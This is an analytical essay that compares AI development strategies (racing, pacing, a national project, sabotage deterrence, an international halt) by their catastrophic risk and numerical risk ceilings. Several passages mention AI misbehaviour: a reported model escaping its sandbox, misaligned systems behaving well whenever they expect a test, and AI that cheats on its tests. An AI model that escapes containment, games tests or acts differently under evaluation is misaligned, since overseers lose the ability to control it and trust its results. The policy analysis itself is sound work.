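# Judging AI development strategies by their risk of catastrophic harm

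## What it means to judge a strategy by catastrophic risk

An AI development strategy is a plan for who builds advanced AI, how fast, under what limits and for what purpose. Current proposals range from letting private companies compete with little interference, through a single government-run project, to an enforced international halt. People often compare these plans by their risk of catastrophe. Barnett and Scher (2025) state the criterion briefly in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*: "we would like to avoid strategies that impose substantial risk of catastrophic harm." Both work on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in technical AI safety research and has turned towards policy since 2023.

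Hardly anyone would defend the opposite of that sentence, but people who accept it can still disagree about every actual plan, because "substantial", "catastrophic" and "strategies" are all vague.

"Substantial" is not defined by a number. Barnett and Scher grade plans as low, mid or high on each kind of harm, and they would keep a stop in place until researchers have "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can bring the risks to zero but holds that the right choices can make them "very small". Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the same phrase in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and concludes that getting there needs many years of slowdown and probably international coordination.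 They disagree partly about facts, since Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They may also disagree about how small "very small" has to be, but without a figure it is hard to tell how much each disagreement contributes.

The judgement also depends on whose strategy it is. A company can choose its own pace and safeguards. A government can regulate or take over the companies on its territory and try to keep advanced chips from its rivals, but only many governments acting together can stop the whole field. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects companies' admissions that they cannot ensure safety alone. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind writes that its framework would mitigate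 risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations gave similar protection. If a careful company leaves the field, the risk it imposes falls to nothing, but the total risk may barely change, or even rise if less careful firms take its place. Leaving therefore easily passes Barnett and Scher's criterion as one company's strategy, whether or not it makes the world safer.

### How large a harm counts as catastrophic

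The lowest bar in common use comes from American state law. California enacted SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. In the text that appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. (A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.) The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model did one of the following:

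- gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The 50 people can be injured rather than killed, so an incident could qualify without any deaths. Neither "foreseeable and material" nor "substantial" is a numerical threshold.

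New York now uses the same definition as California, though older summaries of its law give a different one. As first signed in December 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's wording of more than fifty people or more than $1 billion. California had also lowered its threshold, which was more than 100 people in an earlier draft of SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators seem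 to have settled on fifty without much theory behind the number.

Both state laws use their definition of catastrophic risk to set what large developers must assess, publish and report, and neither sets a level of risk at which a developer has to stop. A threshold as low as $1 billion suits a duty to report, but it would be extremely strict as a test for ruling out whole strategies. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide even without AI, which is 500 times that threshold. The comparison is rough, since the laws count property damage from one incident while the estimate adds up a year of losses, response costs and defence spending. Still, there may be no strategy that would prevent AI systems from ever contributing to a billion-dollar incident.

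The most severe outcome is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, and it counts a permanent dystopia alongside extinction. Even an enormous catastrophe is not existential if humanity can recover from it. Humanity recovered from the Black Death, for example, which killed 200 million people by the paper's figure, at the high end of historians' estimates.

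Catastrophic harm can mean harm to 50 people or to all of the roughly eight billion now alive, a difference of a factor of about 160 million. Most writing on AI strategy is about the upper part of that range, where society could not readily absorb the harm, but authors vary in the scale they mean, and the judgment of a plan can vary with it. Spreading capable but limited models widely might make a billion-dollar cyber incident close to certain without making extinction more likely. Concentrating development in one secure project that aims at superintelligence might raise the risk of extinction but not of such an incident.

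### The harms that strategies risk

Barnett and Scher name four harms as their criteria, and these recur across the literature.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals people did not intend, and people can no longer stop or correct them. Barnett and Scher regard this as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and expect it would probably end in extinction. The real cases so far are small. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. That containment failure fell far short of AI disempowering humanity.

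Misuse covers people who cause mass harm with AI, deliberately or through carelessness. The standard example predates AI. In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a religious cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The injuries would exceed the American statutory threshold a hundredfold, though the deaths alone would fall short of it. The worry is that AI could give such groups expertise they lack. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, though someone would still have had to make them.

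The Cuban Missile Crisis is the usual illustration of the risk of war between great powers. In October 1962, American warships dropped low-explosive depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, its crew did not know whether a world war had already begun, and both its captain and its political officer consented to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be aboard, persuaded the captain to wait for orders. AI could add to this danger in at least two ways. States might attack each other's AI projects for fear of falling behind, or automated weapons might escalate a clash before anyone had time to intervene.

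Lock-in means that a harmful set of values or rulers becomes permanent. History has no full example of it, because every regime so far has either fallen or still could. One scenario that could lead to it is the US national project that Barnett and Scher describe, in which the American government builds a superintelligence that obeys it, shuts down competing projects and potentially forces other nations to submit to a US-led regime. Even a reader who trusts the first people in charge might worry that nobody could ever remove their successors.

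Hendrycks and colleagues instead sort the risks by cause, into malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and rogue AI. Sorting by outcome seems better for judging strategies, since a race is bad mainly because of the outcomes it can lead to. Barnett and Scher accordingly list racing among the factors that make the harms worse. But a strategy can reduce the risk of one outcome while raising the risk of another. A centralised national project can keep dangerous models away from terrorists but make war and lock-in more likely, which is roughly how Barnett and Scher rate it. Anyone who applies a test therefore has to decide whether to add the risks together or set a separate limit for each. The state laws offer little help with this decision, because their list of qualifying incidents mostly leaves out great-power war and lock-in, and both laws exempt lawful activity of the federal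 government, which would cover much of what a national project did.

### Four tests

A screening test rejects every strategy with substantial catastrophic risk before anyone compares benefits. Benefits such as faster growth or better medicine then count only in choosing among the remaining strategies. Barnett and Scher's sentence sets such a test if read strictly, although "would like to avoid" is milder than a prohibition.

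A risk ceiling puts a stated maximum where the screening test has "substantial". The frontier companies have promised something in this direction: under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 they are to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". A ceiling can apply to the probability of a harm or to its expected size. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues prefer expected size, and for each route of attack they calculate

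expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm from a success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and add up the differences across all the routes.

Limiting the probability of harm can lead to a different verdict on a strategy than limiting the expected size of the harm. Suppose one strategy has a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, and another is certain to cause an accident that kills 50. A cap of one in a thousand on the probability of either event would allow only the first strategy, while a cap of 1,000 expected deaths would allow only the second. In practice, companies seldom measure either quantity directly. As a proxy, they use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger required safeguards.

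Weighing the risk means multiplying the harm of a catastrophe by its probability and comparing the result with the strategy's benefits. No level of risk rules out a strategy by itself, so a large enough benefit can justify a high chance of catastrophe. But if the catastrophe is bad enough, almost no benefit can outweigh it.

Marginal risk is the risk that an action adds to, or removes from, a chosen baseline, usually what rivals would do anyway. Amodei describes Anthropic's founding idea in these terms, saying the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it had never existed. OpenAI's safety framework also uses the concept of "marginal risk", so its assessment depends partly on how other developers behave. Any estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is a guess about what other people would have done.

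### A worked example

Suppose the world can choose among three strategies. Racing means that developers build as fast as they can. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. A halt means an enforced international stop until development can resume safely. All the numbers below are invented.

| Strategy | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it goes well | Expected value with catastrophe at 0 | Expected value with catastrophe at −100 |
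|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 20% | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Pacing | 8% | 85 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| Halt | 2% | 60 | 58.8 | 56.8 |

A strategy's expected value is (1 − p) × B + p × C, where p is the chance of catastrophe, B is the value if things go well and C is the value of catastrophe. If racing has p = 0.2, B = 100 and C = 0, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80.

If C is 0, catastrophe means only missing out on the gain, and weighing favours racing by a small margin. If C is −100, catastrophe is as bad as the best outcome is good, and weighing favours pacing by about ten points. Racing and pacing tie when 80 + 0.2C = 78.2 + 0.08C, which gives C = −15. Pacing and the halt tie at about −323, and below that the halt comes out ahead. Weighing can therefore be as strict as minimising the risk, since someone who weighs and thinks catastrophe is more than about three times as bad as the best outcome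 is good would also choose the halt.

A 10% ceiling excludes racing, and pacing then beats the halt on benefits. A 5% ceiling also excludes pacing, which carries an 8% risk, and leaves only the halt. A 1% ceiling excludes even the halt, which carries a 2% risk, so the rule gives no guidance although people still have to do something. A screening test without a number could produce any of these results, depending on whether 8% and 2% count as substantial.

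We cannot apply the marginal test to the table's figures, because they describe choices for the whole world. Suppose instead that rivals will race whatever one company does. In this example, whose figures are also invented, the world's risk is 19% if the company shuts down and 20% if it joins the race. If it paces, which means staying in the field, going slowly and sharing some of its safety methods, the risk is 17%. Compared with shutting down, racing adds one percentage point of risk and pacing removes two, so by the marginal test the company should pace. The chance of catastrophe would still be 17%, well above the 10% ceiling.

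Developers faced decisions of this kind in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's August slowdown to a security incident and to early evidence that a coming model might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks without citing an incident (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if competent work and moderate caution can bring the risk down to "acceptable levels", so he thinks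 Amodei has little choice but to accept that premise.

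## The view that any strategy with substantial catastrophic risk should be ruled out

Supporters of a screening test start from how societies treat other dangers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) notes that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and it calls a risk of that size unacceptable. It points out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. If a company admitted that its reactor had a 10% chance of killing everyone in the country, regulators would reject it without considering the price of its electricity.

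The argument is strongest for extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Governments usually regulate a technology by letting people use it, watching what goes wrong and tightening the rules. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-related wars, bioweapon attacks and economic collapse, so it could presumably learn from them. If AI systems took power permanently, humanity could not correct the mistake. A screening test also keeps benefits out of the decision at the stage where developers have most reason to exaggerate them. Moral philosophy has to settle whether catastrophe is an absolute limit or only a very large harm to weigh against benefits, but the more immediate problem is working out which strategies fail the test.

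### Four strategies and four harms

Barnett and Scher describe four strategies and judge each of them on loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in:

- **Off switch and halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then probably use them for as long as safety research needs.
- **US national project:** the American government takes charge of domestic AI development and races to build superintelligence before any rival.
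- **Light touch:** private companies carry on with little government interference, roughly as they do now.
- **Threat of sabotage:** the great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
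| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Every strategy except the halt has at least one "high", so for anyone who treats "high" as disqualifying, only the halt remains.

The national project does worst. Barnett and Scher expect it to set AI systems to work on AI research, which would make each generation speed up the next and leave developers little time for caution. Developers might not notice that a system was misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from the ones they intended, because a capable system could behave well whenever it expected a test. Barnett and Scher therefore think it hardly matters whether the US or China wins, since a misaligned superintelligence from either country would be just as deadly.

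The risk of war is "high" because rivals would see the project as a bid for world dominance and might try to stop it by force. Barnett and Scher give the example of Russia threatening nuclear war to prevent an AI system from rapidly improving itself. The risk of lock-in is also "high" because, if the project succeeded despite these dangers, one government would hold power that nobody else could challenge.

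The distinctive problem with light-touch regulation is misuse. Barnett and Scher expect companies to release some very capable models openly and to lose others to foreign spies, since no company can yet protect its models against a determined state. They doubt that defensive technology will keep up, as supporters of defensive acceleration hope, because the defences would have to work against every weapon, and biological weapons look much easier to make than to stop. Threats of retaliation also don't help much against a suicidal terrorist. Companies would also be racing one another, so the risk of losing control of AI stays high.

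### Keeping the option to stop

Barnett and Scher concede that governments lack the political will for a halt, so they mainly ask that humanity make sure it is able to halt. They call this ability an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments would need to know where the advanced chips are and what their owners use them for, and some legitimate authority would need the power to order a stop. The machinery could allow for halts of different lengths or for different kinds of AI work.

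People can support building a switch to stop AI development without agreeing on how large the risk is. One person might see a 2% chance that the world will ever need to use it, and another a 60% chance. If the switch would work, both have reason to build it so long as it costs less than 2% of the harm it would prevent. The switch would also help governments against terrorists, which appeals to people who don't worry about misaligned AI.

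But these two people would disagree again when the time came to use the off switch. Barnett and Scher leave open what evidence should trigger it and how many false alarms to tolerate, and they warn that humanity loses if it is pressed too late. If nobody presses it, the companies also keep racing. The table's "low" rating for loss of control therefore applies to the halt, and to the off switch only if people use it in time.

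The halt could have three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that had escaped its developers. They would then pause frontier work for months or years while they set up a more durable arrangement, and finally move to a moratorium that might last decades. The US could begin alone, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A pause by the US and China without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

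Their draft treaty illustrates what a full halt would involve. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models. Nobody could gather more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

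Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware, so the treaty also restricts some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from MIRI's technical governance team, covers how to check that countries comply but leaves open which research to ban. This is a large gap, because too short a list would let progress continue and too long a list would require inspectors to supervise much of computer science.

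### Stopping rivals by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the sabotage strategy and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

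*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning and defends it against critics. A country that alone had superintelligence might be able to disarm even nuclear-armed rivals. Those rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't, so they would want to stop the project before it succeeded. They probably could, because frontier training needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide underground, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try to build superintelligence. The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

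Barnett and Scher's main doubt concerns timing. Deterrence works only as long as

time to detect a project + time to disrupt it < breakout time

where breakout time is how long a country needs to get from permitted work to a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that this process could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years. The whole strategy could turn on that one estimate, although they add that governments could agree on an earlier line.

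The strategy also requires companies to maintain an odd level of security that keeps terrorists out but still lets foreign governments spy on them and break in. Each act of sabotage might also show the victim another gap to close. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, ballistic attacks would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

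Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming deterrence for a danger that comes from the race itself, because states would have a motive to attack each other's projects with or without a doctrine. Clear warnings, shared information and an agreement not to fortify data centres too heavily would at least make a miscalculation less likely. This is a good answer to anyone comparing MAIM with an unmanaged race, but a weaker one to anyone who would rule out every strategy with substantial catastrophic risk, because a strategy can be safer than an unmanaged race and still carry a high risk of war.

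Their other reply, which narrows the gap between the two camps, is that deterrence is a route to verified agreements, since wary governments would not accept a halt that nobody could enforce. The original paper lists ways for states to verify compliance, including location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Barnett and Scher say that a sabotage regime with enough monitoring and fewer data centres would resemble their off switch. Two rows of the table would then describe nearly the same arrangement, yet one is rated "high" for war and the other "low".

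### The three filters

In *The Three Filters* (2026), Alex Amadori proposes an even stricter screen. Amadori works at ControlAI, which campaigns for international coordination on superintelligence, though the essay gives his personal views. He argues that a plan fails unless it avoids all three of these outcomes: war between nuclear powers, misaligned AI that kills everyone, and a permanent dictatorship under whoever controls the AI. His filters don't include terrorism, which weighs heavily against light-touch regulation in Barnett and Scher's table.

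Amadori traces all three outcomes to the same pressure. Superintelligence would give its owner an unbeatable advantage, so every competitor has a reason to take one more shortcut, and each shortcut looks small on its own. A state losing the race would expect to lose everything. He thinks it would go well beyond covert sabotage and might attack the rival's power grid, back a coup or invade.

The same pressure makes misalignment more likely, because developers make their systems only as safe as customers need them to be. Software engineers, for example, tolerate an AI that sometimes cheats on its tests if they usually catch it. That standard offers little protection when companies give AI a task it has never been given before, such as running AI research.

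On dictatorship, Amadori describes a responsible company that gets ahead and plans to use its lead well. Its good intentions end up making no difference, because its own government takes over the project before it is finished, probably under military secrecy. If the government is slow, a foreign state steals the technology instead.

On this view, technical safety research addresses one of the three filters, and a race for national dominance fails all of them. Amadori thinks the only way to pass all three is international coordination strong enough to slow or stop progress towards superintelligence, together with wide public understanding of the danger.

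The filters are a good objection to presenting a partial solution as a complete plan. But Amadori goes further and calls any approach that gives way to competitive pressure "completely useless". Suppose the chance of getting past each of the three filters is 50%, given success at the earlier ones. The chance of passing all three is then 12.5%, and research that completely solved misalignment would raise it to 25%. Those odds would still be terrible, but the research would be useful because it would double humanity's chance of survival.

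Amadori would answer that safety research doesn't improve the odds, because "all alignment work is capabilities work". His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind the first ChatGPT, which made models better at doing what people asked and therefore much more capable. The example is fair, but it doesn't show that all alignment work increases capabilities. Removing a model's knowledge of how to make nerve agents, for instance, makes it safer without obviously making it better at anything.

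Amadori also says much less about how his own plan would fare. A monitored halt could lead to war if one country suspected another of running a secret project, and it could lead to dictatorship if the people in charge of the monitoring abused their position. He may be right that it would still do better than the alternatives, but that would mean comparing risks, when the filters are supposed to be pass or fail.

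### Putting the burden of proof on the builders

Both of these arguments try to show that particular strategies are dangerous, whereas the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* puts the burden of proof on developers. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. A project therefore stays banned if nobody knows whether it is safe. Similarly, medicines regulators require manufacturers to show that a drug is safe.

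Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the call's launch on 22 October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* gave an early count of more than 50,000 signatures, and the organisers later reported 71,390. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, as well as Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon.

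Stuart Russell, another AI scientist who signed, doesn't regard it as a ban in the usual sense. He describes it as a proposal to "require adequate safety measures" in the organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). He has a point, since the text says what would end the prohibition. But "broad scientific consensus" is about as vague as "substantial risk", and the condition about public support isn't about safety, so a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal if the public didn't want it.

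The prohibition is also narrower than Barnett and Scher's halt. It covers only superintelligence and doesn't specify how to tell when a company is getting close to it, so a developer could keep training stronger models while denying that superintelligence was the aim. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty partly to fill in these details.

Hardin also reports a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The 64% figure is better evidence for the Statement than the 5% figure. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the latter that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that 95% could include people who have no opinion, or who reject unregulated development but still want their country to get there first.

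### How far the ratings support the halt

Barnett and Scher say that the ratings are their own analysis and follow mainly from how they describe each strategy. They don't define the boundary between "mid" and "high" or give a probability for either rating. Other people could fill in the table differently, so it is worth checking which changes would affect the result.

Even if alignment turned out to be easy and every rating for loss of control fell to "low", this view would still rule out the national project, which is "high" for war and lock-in, and light-touch regulation, which is "high" for misuse. The case against the sabotage strategy is more fragile because it rests on a single "high", for war. A reader who accepted Hendrycks and Khoja's argument and lowered that rating to "mid" would have two acceptable strategies, sabotage and the halt. A reader who counted "mid" as substantial risk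 would have none, since the halt is "mid" for lock-in.

That "mid" makes sense, because somebody has to control most of the world's advanced chips during a halt. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the governing council starts with just two members, the US and China, so that it can act quickly. Barnett and Scher reply that they see no safe route to superintelligence without some coordinated control, and that a treaty with the same rules for everyone is harder to abuse than one country's victory.

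MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of its report is more optimistic. It describes the risk of lock-in as "relatively low" if countries build the off switch together, and as more severe if the halt comes after one country has gained a decisive lead. The summary offers no new evidence for the lower rating, but the distinction is useful because the danger of a halt seems to depend heavily on how it comes about.

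A bigger problem is that the table describes each strategy as if someone had managed to carry it out. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, but the difficulty doesn't affect the halt's risk ratings. They seem to treat sabotage less generously. Its "high" rating for war comes largely from the chance that deterrence breaks down, but a halt can break down too.

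With some invented figures, let a successful halt carry a 2% risk of catastrophe and a race 20%. If an attempt to arrange a halt has a 10% chance of success and the world otherwise races, the total risk is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%

That is better than 20%, but still far above 2%. If a failed attempt left behind more distrust and a more dangerous race, with a risk of 23%, the total would be 20.9%, slightly worse than never trying. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their plan assumes a halt is politically and technically feasible. They propose the off switch as a way to make progress before anyone knows whether states would agree to a halt.

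They also call the halt "not a complete strategy", because they mostly leave open what people should do during it. Their suggestions include increasing human intelligence and running a cautious international research project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Since the halt would end only once researchers had justified confidence in safety, development afterwards would be low-risk almost by definition. But it is unclear whether the halt could last that long. If algorithms kept improving, dangerous work would need fewer and fewer chips, and inspectors would have to watch more of the world's computers every year. A very long halt could therefore make the lock-in problem worse.

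The choice of four strategies also matters. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), which Barnett and Scher name among the earlier work most similar to theirs, compares three strategies. One is cooperative development, in which several regulated developers work under international rules and build defensive technology first. The others are strategic advantage, which closely resembles the US national project, and a global moratorium.

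The strategy that Martin and colleagues prefer depends on how hard alignment is and how soon AI could do any job a remote worker can. If that is more than 20 years away, they favour cooperative development however hard alignment is. If it is less than five years away and alignment is easy, they lean towards strategic advantage. They prefer a moratorium when alignment is very hard and time is fairly short, and they also see a case for one when such AI is only a year or two away, even if alignment is easy. They assume that all three strategies are possible, though they consider a moratorium the hardest to achieve.

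Part of the disagreement is factual. Barnett and Scher believe that alignment is hard and that dangerous systems are probably years or decades away. Martin and colleagues would also recommend a moratorium at the shorter end of that range. But the two groups also apply different tests. Martin and colleagues expect a national project racing for strategic advantage to worsen international tensions and leave the world dependent on a single project, but they still prefer it under some conditions because the other options look worse. Barnett and Scher rule out any strategy with substantial catastrophic risk, so they would reject the national project for its risks of war and lock-in even if alignment were easy.

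Barnett and Scher's table has no row for cooperative development. They discuss something close to it as one way the light-touch strategy might end, with the US and China monitoring each other while both slowly improve their AI. They object that nobody can yet reliably tell a misaligned system from a safe one, so no treaty could ban only the misaligned ones. This is probably their best argument against cooperative development, and it would weaken if researchers learned to test for alignment.

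## The view that risk should be held below a stated number

Barnett and Scher never say how probable a "high" risk is. Regulators of reactors and aircraft set numerical limits because manufacturers need to know whether a design is safe enough to build. Some researchers want governments to do the same for AI. A stated number would let outsiders check developers against a standard set before a project began, and developers could go ahead with any work whose risk stayed below the limit.

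### How engineers set a ceiling

A risk ceiling specifies the severity of a harm, its maximum probability, and the period over which that probability is measured. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, collects examples from other industries. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024).

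Many industries set two limits on risk, as the British nuclear regulator does. Above the upper limit, the activity can't go ahead, however expensive it would be to make it safer. Between the limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule gives operators a reason to keep reducing risk once it is below the upper limit, though critics find it vague and say it stifles innovation.

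For accidents that could kill many people at once, regulators often draw the ceiling as a line on a graph, with the number of deaths on one axis and the yearly frequency on the other. A design passes if all its possible accidents fall below the line. The Dutch nuclear regulator allows an accident that kills 10 × N people a yearly probability of at most

10⁻⁵ / N²

which gives the following limits:

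| Deaths | N | Highest yearly probability | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

Because the formula divides by N², an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times less likely. The Dutch regulator therefore treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as much worse than a hundred accidents that kill ten each. If the formula divided by N instead, the last column would be the same in every row.

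Other regulators set different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. A ceiling copied from another industry could therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 depending on which rule is copied.

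### A ceiling for human extinction

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell starts from a tolerable meltdown risk of one in ten million per year for nuclear power. He reasons that the yearly limit for extinction has to be stricter, somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

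Both ends of that ratio imply a yearly extinction risk of about one in a thousand. The article also quotes much higher figures from company leaders, including Amodei's 25% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity, but these have no stated time period. A 25% risk spread evenly over 25 years is about 1.1% per year. If all of that were extinction risk, it would be between one million and eleven million times Russell's ceiling.

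More optimistic forecasts are also far above Russell's ceiling. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that due to AI. Those 3 points amount to about 0.04% per year, or 40,000 times the looser end of Russell's range. The paper also lists the estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who dismisses the danger, as below 0.01%, which could still be over 100 times too high if it covers the same period. The forecasters attribute the other 2 points to causes besides AI. Those causes alone would put humanity over Russell's ceiling, so it makes sense only as a limit on the risk that AI adds.

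Russell's figure depends heavily on his starting point, a limit of one in ten million per year for a meltdown. That is a thousand times stricter than the American requirement for core damage, although core damage doesn't always become a full meltdown. But his next step is lenient, because he lowers the acceptable probability only ten- to a hundredfold for extinction, which would kill millions of times more people than a meltdown.

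A more consistent extension of nuclear rules gives a much lower number. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* was written in 2000, amid fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. It starts from British policy on radioactive waste, which doesn't accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Holding the risk of killing everyone on Earth to the same number of expected deaths gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The paper argues for a limit far below that, because large disasters deserve extra caution. Extending the Dutch line to eight billion deaths, which it wasn't designed for, would give a limit of about 10⁻²³.

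None of the estimates above could show that superintelligence meets any of these numbers, so for now it hardly matters which number is right. A ceiling at this level would forbid superintelligence, as a screening test would, but developers would at least know what they had to prove.

A limit borrowed from nuclear safety also includes a judgement about benefits. When American regulators set their nuclear safety goals, they compared nuclear power with coal, which produces the same electricity. Some people expect benefits from superintelligence that no other technology offers, and they might reasonably accept a higher limit. Others might say that no benefit justifies any avoidable risk of extinction.

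### Thresholds that inform decisions

Most later proposals for AI build on Koessler and colleagues, who are more cautious than Russell about how to use a number. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and then work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers safeguards that must bring the estimated risk back below the limit.

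Supporters of this view give several reasons for fixing a limit in advance. Once companies have built a model, they have a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable. A common unit such as expected deaths would help them divide their safety budget sensibly between work on threats like cyberattacks and biological weapons. Regulators could also limit the risk without specifying the safeguards, which might soon be out of date.

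A company that can't change the limit might understate the risk instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest making this harder by splitting the estimate between assessors. One could estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so neither would know what answer the company needed.

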